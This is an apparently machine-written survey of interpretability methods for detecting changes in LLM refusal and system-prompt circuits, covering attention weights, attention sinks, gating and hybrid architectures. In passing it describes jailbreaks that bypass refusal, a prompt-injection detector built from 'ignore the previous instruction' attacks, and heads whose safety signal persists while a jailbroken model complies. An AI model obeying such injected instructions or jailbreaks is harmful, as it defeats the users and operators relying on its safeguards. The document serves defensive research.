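# Measuring attention weights and activation geometry to detect changes in safety-relevant circuits

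## What is measured, and what counts as a safety-relevant circuit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time by computing a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train these models to behave safely. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and it should follow the rules in its system prompt, the block of instructions that a company places before the user's first message. Some computation inside the model produces this behaviour. An unusual wording may fail to trigger that computation, a long conversation may weaken it, and further training may alter it.

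Researchers look for changes in safety-relevant circuits by measuring attention weights and the geometry of activations. Attention weights are the proportions in which one part of the model draws on each earlier piece of text. Activations are the vectors of numbers inside the model, and their geometry includes, for example, how far and in which direction the activations for harmful requests lie from those for harmless ones. Anyone with access to a model's internals can easily collect both, but it is much harder to tell whether a change in these measurements reflects a change in the computation that keeps the model safe.

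### One harmful request, step by step

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) studies refusal using pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. For example, one prompt asks for an explanation of how to make a bomb from everyday items, and the other replaces "bomb" with "model".

The bomb request first passes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model looks up a vector for each token, and this vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. Attention heads, several of them in parallel, read from the current and earlier positions and write a result to the current one. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. With normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the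 Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that the components below have written.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. The model uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the text, and runs again to choose the next one. If the most likely continuation begins "I can't", the model is probably about to refuse.

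Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. When the model processes the last word of the request, it can use "bomb" only because a head has moved information from that position. An MLP neuron takes input from a single position and cannot compare words. In Chu and colleagues' account of refusal, which builds on this difference, early and middle-layer heads detect the harmful word, MLP neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and other heads turn it into a refusal while the model writes its answer.

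### Where a head reads and what it copies

For a head working at position $i$, let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head's output is

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The four $W$ matrices are fixed once training ends, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. $W_Q$ turns the current position $i$ into a query, and $W_K$ turns each available position $j$ into a key. Softmax converts the match between query and key into the attention weight $A_{ij}$, a share between 0 and 1. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from position $j$ and what it writes at position $i$.

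*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides an attention head into a query-key part, which determines where the head reads, and an output-value part, which determines what it copies from there. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but heads in large models have the same basic form. It shows that the two parts are separable with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice, with the attention weights recorded on the first run and held fixed on the second. On the second run, what a head writes is a linear function of what it reads.

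A head's contribution from a token is its attention weight multiplied by the vector its output-value part produces for that token. Suppose one head gives "bomb" a weight of 0.6 and produces a vector of length 0.1, so it writes a vector of length 0.06. A second head gives "bomb" a weight of only 0.1 but produces a vector of length 5, so it writes a vector of length 0.5, about eight times as long. A map of attention weights would highlight the first head, even though the second contributes more. Attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of weight but supply little content, are a common example of this mismatch.

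*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) froze attention weights to follow information through a model, so it could show what moved between positions but not why attention heads moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question. For example, when a text about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The earlier method could only trace this answer to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads were matching, among other things, a signal on that token marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the signal from the key side alone, the model offered generic aunt names instead.

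### Observation and intervention

*Certified Circuits* (2026) divides interpretability methods into observational and interventional ones. Observational methods record numbers while the model runs normally. They include measuring attention weights, measuring distances between activations, and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from activations. Researchers often grade a probe or other detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

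Intervening means changing the computation and observing the result. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch matters. Copying an activation from the harmless "model" run into the "bomb" run tests whether refusal needs the original activation. Copying from the "bomb" run into the "model" run tests whether that activation is enough to cause refusal.

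These tests can disagree. If either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, activating one is enough to cause the refusal, but disabling one doesn't prevent it. If the refusal requires both heads, disabling one prevents it, but activating only one doesn't cause it.

The usual behavioural measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends on both the model and the test set. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples with written reasoning. Its attack success rate was 6.7% on one collection of harmful prompts and 45.3% on another, although the same automated judge scored both.

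Studying obedience to a system prompt by observation can give very different results from studying it by intervention. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose, then put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts. A probe on its activations just before it began to answer predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. Part of that accuracy was easy to achieve, since a classifier given only which conflict it was, how the instructions were phrased and which one was in the system prompt reached 0.80.

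Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to push the model towards following the system prompt by adding a direction to its activations, on a subset of four conflicts. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 0.530. A direction can therefore distinguish the outcomes well but have little effect on behaviour when added to the activations. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had also decoded conflicts between system and user instructions early in the network, but steering vectors built from social cues such as authority strengthened instruction-following regardless of who had given the instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose rules of format and style because a program can check them, so their result may not carry over to rules about safety.

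Interventions can also give misleading results. In one intervention setting, the model appeared to obey the system prompt in 27.6% of cases, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

### A circuit is defined by what it causes

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of components and the connections between them that jointly contribute to a behaviour. A safety-relevant circuit is one whose joint computation causes a safety behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or obeying a system prompt. Showing that a circuit causes the behaviour requires intervening on the model. *MechRL* (2026) describes two such tests. Ablating the circuit should make the behaviour collapse, and a random set of connections of the same size should not be able to produce the behaviour.

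Many components are active during a refusal without causing it. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, located the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and benign prompts, both in instruction-tuned models, which refuse, and in their base models, which mostly do not. In both, these neurons were concentrated in the late layers. On 100 harmful prompts, setting them to zero cut the instruction-tuned models' refusal rates from 90% to 34% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the base models, zeroing them mostly changed the content of the output.

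The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most base models rarely refused to begin with, and the one that refused most, Qwen2.5-72B, did fall from 35% to 21%. Amplifying the neurons gave better evidence. When the researchers doubled the neurons' activity on a question about picking a lock, the small instruction-tuned Llama refused more firmly, while its base version still produced text about padlocks. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and benign prompts had come to control refusal only after further training.

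In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found attention heads that still respond strongly to a harmful request even when a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusal, makes the model comply. Monitoring those heads would therefore show a safety signal even though the model was not behaving safely.

Chu and colleagues identified their detection heads by observing how much more attention the final token gives to "bomb" than to "model". Ablating these heads weakened the output of the later refusal heads, while ablating random heads had little effect. An earlier component could still have driven both groups, so they swapped only the detection heads' output between the "bomb" and "model" runs. In five of six models, inserting the harmless version closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' output, and the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%.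 In the sixth, Llama-3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The connection is causal in most of these models, but a good part of the signal must reach the refusal heads by other routes.

Other results count against a single compact mechanism. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), replacing the output of individual heads did not reverse any of ten refusals of harmful requests. Either redundant support for refusal or a test of the wrong heads would explain this result. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, a small model, on a grammatical task in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives away the milk, and the model must identify who receives it. They found two subgraphs that each solved the task perfectly with the rest of the network switched off, and that shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. Refusal may not work in the same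 way as this task, but it is safer to speak of *a* refusal circuit than of *the* refusal circuit, because damage to one set of components may leave another that can still produce the behaviour.

### Three kinds of change

A measurement can change between inputs, along a conversation, or between checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. The bomb and model prompts are an example of the first, since they are two texts given to the same checkpoint. In a conversation the checkpoint also stays fixed, but the text grows, and the concern is whether instructions at the beginning keep their influence as messages are added. A comparison between checkpoints uses the same text with different versions of the model.

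A shop's AI assistant might have a 100-token system prompt that forbids advice on medicine doses. At the start of a new chat, it would answer a question about delivery but refuse one about doses. The activations would differ because the questions differ. The model is the same in both cases, and there is no earlier conversation.

If the chat grows from 200 tokens to 2,000, the span mass on the system prompt (the sum of a head's attention weights over those 100 tokens) would drop from 0.5 to 0.05 for a head that scored every token equally. This drop happens without any retraining, and the model may still refuse the dose question. If the shop then fine-tunes the model and the assistant answers the dose question in a new chat with identical text, the cause is the change in the checkpoint.

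Nguyen and colleagues made comparisons of this last kind. They trained three base models to refuse, using imitation of good answers, imitation with written reasoning, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. They then measured the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, this direction moved away from its position in the base model and differed between methods. ORPO needs paired answers, so it used a different training set, which may explain part of its difference.

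A checkpoint's behaviour can also change while the attention weights under observation stay the same. Chu and colleagues edited Llama-3 by doubling $W_O$ in the top 3% of detection heads. Because $W_O$ plays no part in the attention weights in the head equation, the edited heads in the lowest affected layer attend to the same positions in the same proportions as before on the same text, but their outputs are twice as large. The share of safe responses to prompts carrying an optimised jailbreak suffix rose from 72% to 97%.

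## Quantities computed from attention weights, and what distorts them

For a text of $n$ tokens, each head produces a triangular table of attention weights, in which each row shows how much one position attends to itself and to each earlier position. A 2,000-token prompt produces about two million weights per head, so researchers reduce the table to a few numbers before they compare inputs or checkpoints. Safety studies often keep only the last row, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position.

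### Span mass, entropy and divergence

The span mass of a stretch of text $S$, read from position $i$, is

$$m_S(i)=\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}.$$

Span mass doesn't change when attention moves between tokens inside the span. In the shop assistant's system prompt, for example, a head could shift its weight from "never" to "give" in "never give advice on medicine doses" without changing the span mass.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight:

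$$H(i)=-\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}.$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 bits when one token gets all the attention and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ tokens get equal shares. It doesn't depend on which tokens those are, so a head that attends only to the last token of the system prompt has the same entropy as one that attends only to the last token of an attacker's command.

A divergence compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, position by position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

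$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

It depends on which distribution comes first, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M).$$

This version is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit. Both change whenever attention weight moves, even between words unrelated to safety. Both also require matching positions, which two checkpoints have when they are run on the same text. To compare prompts of different lengths, a researcher must first add up the weights over spans that both prompts contain.

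Suppose a head divides its weight between the first token, an instruction and other text, and does so differently on two inputs.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Instruction | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Other text | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Entropy over the three groups | 1.18 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Instruction's share outside the first token | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The instruction's span mass falls threefold and the entropy halves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 bits in one direction and 0.17 in the other, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.05. Yet the head still divides its remaining attention, after the first token, equally between the instruction and the other text. Raising the first token's pre-softmax score by 1.35 and leaving every other score unchanged turns the first column into the second, so that one change could explain all of these results.

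Both figures for the instruction are correct. The constant share of one half means the head still divides its attention between the instruction and the other text in the same proportion. The threefold fall means the head copies a third as much from the instruction as before, provided the vectors it copies are the same. A study that reports only the share would fail to detect a head that had almost stopped copying from both the instruction and the other text.

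*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) uses a share of this kind to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. It divides the weight on the trusted task by the combined weight on the trusted task and the untrusted content, so weight on the first token doesn't affect the result. Such ratios are unreliable when both weights are small. A head with 0.001 on the trusted text and 0.0002 on the untrusted text scores 0.83, although it puts almost no weight on either.

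### Attention sinks and massive activations

The 0.70 on the first token is realistic. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Punctuation and other delimiters, which also carry little content, can become sinks too.

Researchers define attention sinks differently. Under one rule in the survey, a token is a sink if the total weight it receives from all positions is more than some multiple of the average total, for instance 1,000 times. Because each row of weights sums to 1, the average total is always 1, so no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could pass that test. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, count a head as sink-like if the first token's weight, averaged over the first 64 positions, exceeds 0.3.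 Sink counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which are a few entries in the residual stream that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. These activations appear at a few tokens, mostly the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is either the attention step or the feed-forward step of a layer) add the extreme values to the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, the values persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 adds the extreme values and block 62 cancels them.

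These values can distort measurements of geometry as well as attention. If the first token of a 20-token prompt has an entry of 1,000, that token alone adds 50 to the prompt's average activation, in a coordinate where other tokens may have entries near 1. The extreme values also barely depend on the prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the first token's activation across different tasks in Qwen3-4B and found that its length and direction stayed nearly constant once the massive activation had appeared. If a comparison includes the first token, two unrelated prompts could therefore look almost identical by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). Using only the last token's activation avoids most of this problem.

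### Why sinks form

The most common explanation for sinks is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Putting weight on a sink, from which the head copies little, lets the head do almost nothing. A sigmoid, by contrast, scores each token separately and lets the total vary. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained with a sigmoid instead of the softmax and found that the sinks largely disappeared.

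That explains why a head needs somewhere to put unneeded attention, but not why it uses the first token. Li and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Later tokens average over many others, which reduces their variance, but the first token can attend only to itself. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's unusual variance activates a few very strong neurons in an early feed-forward network. These neurons write large values into a handful of coordinates, and the next layer's heads respond to those values by attending strongly to the first token.

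The team then turned the token at index 10 into a new sink by preventing it from attending to earlier tokens. Amplifying the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but lengthening the output vector did not. These interventions are good evidence that variance is a cause of sinks in this model.

Chen and colleagues investigate why training makes the activations so large. During training, gradients flow backwards along the attention weights, so a token that many positions attend to receives gradients from all of them. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. A normalisation step before each block shrinks the gradient more when the activation is larger, which creates pressure to enlarge the activation. To test this, they trained models with a modified value path that weakened those gradients, and the massive activations shrank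 while the attention sinks remained.

The two accounts describe different processes, which is why massive activations produce sinks in one and sinks produce massive activations in the other. When a trained model of the usual design reads a prompt, the massive activation comes first, and Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the next layer. During training, sinks can drive the development of massive activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress each separately without harming language modelling, so neither strictly requires the other. A drop in massive activations between two checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that attention has changed.

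### Weighting by value norm

If a sink contributes little, a better measure should discount it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token actually adds to the head's output:

$$c_{ij}=\lVert A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j\rVert=A_{ij}\,\lVert W_OW_V\,x_j\rVert.$$

The second factor is the value norm, which is the length of the vector the head would copy from a token if it gave that token all its weight. Suppose that in the example above, the first token has a value norm of 0.1 and the instruction has a value norm of 2. On the first input, the first token contributes $0.70\times0.1=0.07$ and the instruction contributes $0.15\times2=0.30$. On the second input, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.10. The sink's contribution stays below 0.1 on both inputs, while the instruction's falls by two thirds.

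Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. For this token, value norms were small where weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation. Common words also had small value norms, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

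For the remaining tokens, the correction is often small. The value norm typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, though in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The researchers also trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each word with its translation. Norm-weighted attention gave more accurate matches than raw weights. Few attention measures have been checked against an external standard like this.

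Norm weighting measures the length of each token's contribution but not its direction. Two tokens can contribute long vectors that cancel each other out, and a long vector at right angles to the refusal direction doesn't move the activation along that direction. Norm weighting also doesn't settle the wider dispute over whether attention explains behaviour.

### What a gate changes

Some newer models give heads another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's result by a gate before it reaches $W_O$:

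$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=W_O\Big(g_i\odot\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}W_Vx_j\Big),\qquad g_i=\sigma(W_gx_i).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each entry of the gate to a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate depends on the query position. If the head has nothing useful to add there, the gate's entries can be close to 0, and the head no longer needs to put its attention weight on the first token.

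Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model and compared the first token's average attention weight with the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the head's result, one per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the head's result, one per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the head's result, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
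| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the head's result, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |

The gate that most reduces attention sinks is specific to each head and depends on the input. Gating the value vectors removes most of the massive activation but leaves a sink, with almost 30% of the attention weight on the first token.

Gating removes one distortion from the measurement but adds another, because the gate acts after the attention weights, which therefore don't reflect it. Suppose an ungated head gives an instruction a weight of 0.15 and a gated head gives it 0.60, with a value norm of 2 in both. If every entry of the gate is 0.05, the gated head contributes only 0.06, a fifth of the ungated head's 0.30, even though its span mass is four times as high. A gate value of 0.05 is hardly extreme, since the average in the best version was 0.116.

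Multiplying the attention weight by the gate's average only partly accounts for the gate's effect. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found that the gate in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model weakened sink-aligned patterns more than others. Sink-aligned patterns kept 74% of their standardised variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Replacing each gate with its average over coordinates raised these figures to 95.7% and 99.0%, removing most of the selective effect. A norm-weighted measure for such a model should apply the full gate to each token's value vector before multiplying by $W_O$.

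OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned bias in place of a sink token, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). The bias competes with the tokens in the softmax, so the weights on actual text sum to less than 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 discards the information about how much the head attended to the text at all. Span masses from gpt-oss, a gated Qwen model and an older Llama are three different quantities, so ranking the models by how much they attend to a system prompt would mean little.

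### Averages, prompt length and chat templates

Many plots average the weights over all heads. If the span mass on a system prompt falls from 0.60 to 0.10 in one head out of 32, the average falls by less than 0.02. Opposite changes in two heads can leave the average unchanged. Averaging over layers hides differences just as much. The 46.7% average in Qiu and colleagues' ungated model included a layer that put 83% of its weight on the first token.

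Averaging attention distributions across heads before computing entropy can give a different result from averaging the heads' entropies. If two heads each put all their weight on a single token, but on different tokens, each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Averaging their distributions first gives an entropy of 1 bit, which looks like one head dividing its attention between the two tokens.

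Selecting heads avoids some of this. Gupta and Tembey ran 30 normal sentences and 30 synthetic injections through each model and kept the heads whose mean attention to the trusted instruction dropped under attack by more than four times the sum of the two sets' standard deviations. This left 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. All the synthetic attacks used the same simple wording, which told the model to ignore the previous instruction and output a given word, so the procedure may overlook heads that respond only to subtler attacks.

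A longer text lowers the span mass of a fixed prompt, as in the shop assistant's chat, and also raises the maximum possible entropy. Attention spread evenly over 200 tokens has an entropy of 7.6 bits, compared with 11.0 bits over 2,000 tokens. Dividing entropy by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, gives both a maximum of 1. But a head that always attends to the same five tokens would then appear to become more focused as the text grows.

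The chat template, the fixed wrapper of role markers around each message, causes subtler errors. Some models place a special marker at the start of every text, and that marker becomes the sink. Qwen3-4B adds no such marker, as Shi and colleagues point out, so the sink falls on whatever token comes first. If a researcher feeds in a system prompt without its template, the prompt's first word becomes the sink. In the worked example, counting the first token as part of the instruction would make the instruction's span mass appear to rise from 0.85 to 0.95, even though the rest of the instruction had lost two thirds of its attention.

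Gupta and Tembey put every attack and every harmless control into the same wrapper, with the same system message and field names. As they built the prompt, they recorded where each span began and ended, then decoded the tokens to check the boundaries. Searching for the text afterwards is riskier, because an attacker may have copied the trusted instruction into the untrusted part.

### Getting the weights out of current models

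Users of a closed model's API cannot see its attention weights. Even with an open model, the software may never store them. A plain implementation computes the full table of attention weights for each head. With 32 heads and 10,000 tokens, a single layer has 3.2 billion attention weights, which take up 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention kernels work through the table in small blocks and discard each block after using it. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to the slower "eager" implementation for their attention measurements. A study that needs only the last row can save the queries and keys and separately compute that row, which has 10,000 weights per head.

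Hybrid models present a harder problem because some of their layers have no attention weights of the usual kind. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines a hybrid as a model that keeps full attention in a subset of its layers and uses linear attention in the others. A linear attention layer carries a running summary of the text. In its general form, as Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) write it in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, the summary at position $t$ and the layer's output are

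$$S_t=F_tS_{t-1}+k_t^\top v_t,\qquad y_t=q_tS_tW_O.$$

Here $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value as row vectors, and $F_t$ determines how much of the old summary is kept. The summary $S_t$ has a fixed size, so the memory and computation needed per token don't grow with the length of the text. If $F_t$ is the identity, the whole summary is kept and the output becomes $\sum_{j\le t}(q_tk_j^\top)\,v_jW_O$. The coefficients $q_tk_j^\top$ resemble attention weights, but they can be negative and need not sum to 1, so a span mass computed from them can't be read as a share of total attention.

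Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has only ten full-attention layers (3, 7 and so on up to 39), each preceded by three linear-attention layers. A system prompt can affect the answer through the thirty linear layers without affecting the measured weights. If span mass falls at the ten full-attention layers, the model may no longer be using the instruction, or it may now be using it through the linear layers.

Some evidence suggests that hybrids retrieve information differently. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted models' predictions by three mechanisms for finding an item earlier in the text. In two hybrids, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half the predictions fitted none of the three. Qwen3.5 4B, which has the same three-to-one layout as Qwen3.6, stayed within the range of ordinary models on the study's main measure. The study tested only retrieval, and refusal may not follow the same split.

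Massive activations persist in hybrids, but in a different pattern. Su and colleagues found that they spike just before each full-attention layer. They mostly subside between spikes when one layer in twelve uses full attention, but stay high and form a plateau when one in three does. The pattern recurred in twelve public models, including gated Qwen3.5 models, so researchers can't safely ignore it in gated models. A researcher who compares activation sizes at two neighbouring layers of a hybrid may just be comparing a spike with a trough.

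The models' performance also depends on the spikes. Setting only the four largest entries to zero at the input of each full-attention layer cut average accuracy on downstream tasks by 22% to 64%. Deleting these entries from the running model is therefore a severe intervention, although it is reasonable to leave them out of a distance calculation. In the Kimi Linear models, the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints had spikes in the same places but of different sizes, so a difference in spike size between two checkpoints may reflect ordinary further training.

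By late 2026 these designs are common among open models. The LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, which covers 101 model descriptions, lists 15 models with linear-attention hybrids, including Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3. Another seven use other kinds of recurrent layers, and one of those has no attention at all. A further 27 mix global layers with local ones, in which a head can attend only to a nearby window of text. Others use sparse attention, which attends only to selected earlier tokens, or compress groups of tokens before attending to them. In total, 57 of the 101 models have at least one of these types of layer.

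The count understates how far recent designs have moved because it includes models as old as GPT-2, and it doesn't measure market share because it ignores how many people use each model. Developers also haven't all moved in the same direction. MiniMax returned from linear to full attention for its M2 model, then adopted sparse attention for M3.

Local, sparse and compressed layers produce attention weights, but these are easy to misread. In a layer with a 2,048-token window, span mass on the system prompt is exactly zero once the prompt is more than 2,048 tokens back, even if the model still follows it. Sparse attention also produces exact zeros, which can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. In a compressed layer, each weight belongs to a group of tokens, and a group may include tokens from both the system prompt and the user's message. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical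 Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 reuses its selection of tokens across layers. In such a model, several layers may attend to the same instruction only because they share one selection.

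## Whether attention weights explain what a model does

Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a question about medicine doses. At the position where the refusal begins, one head puts a weight of 0.4 on the word "doses" in the system prompt, and it is tempting to conclude that this word caused the refusal. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The weight measures how much the head reads from that position.
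- The position still holds the content of the word "doses".
- What the head reads there affects the output.
- No other path through the model does the same work.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Attention sinks show that a token can get a large weight even when the model takes very little information from it, and weighting by value norm only partly corrects this. Researchers began testing the other assumptions in 2019, mostly on models far smaller and simpler than today's.

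### Shuffled and adversarial attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that were common before transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about a passage.

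Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They compared the word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and the gradient, and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. On posts about baseball and hockey, τ between attention and the gradient was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes.

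On average, the two importance measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ, but that noise should also have weakened the agreement between the two importance measures.

They also expected different weights to give different predictions. Keeping the hidden states fixed, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely changed. They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", yet both gave an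 output of 0.01, which is strongly negative.

The arithmetic of a binary classifier shows how this can happen. Its output is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t\,\theta^\top h_t\Big),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $h_t$ is the word's hidden state and $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters. If $\theta^\top h_t$ is −4.6 for every word, the output is 0.01 whatever the weights are. A BiLSTM can spread the negative verdict over the hidden states of the whole review, and then it hardly matters where the attention falls.

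Attention mattered more when a few words were enough to determine the answer. For hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, shuffling the weights substantially changed the prediction, and adversarial weights were hard to find.

### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but objected to their adversarial search, which set the weights directly and separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. They also argued that one valid explanation does not rule out another. They proposed four tests and ran them on binary BiLSTM classifiers.

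Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets because shuffling weights that a model doesn't need reveals little.

Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between these ordinary models, so the adversarial weights for those notes are less remarkable. A comparison of checkpoints needs the same kind of baseline, because attention would change somewhat even if a developer just repeated the training with a new random seed.

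The third test used one model's attention weights in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word without its context and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. They compared the network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
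| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat the small network's own weights on every task, so they pick out words that matter. That doesn't prove the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, because its hidden states could have supplied the same information from other positions.

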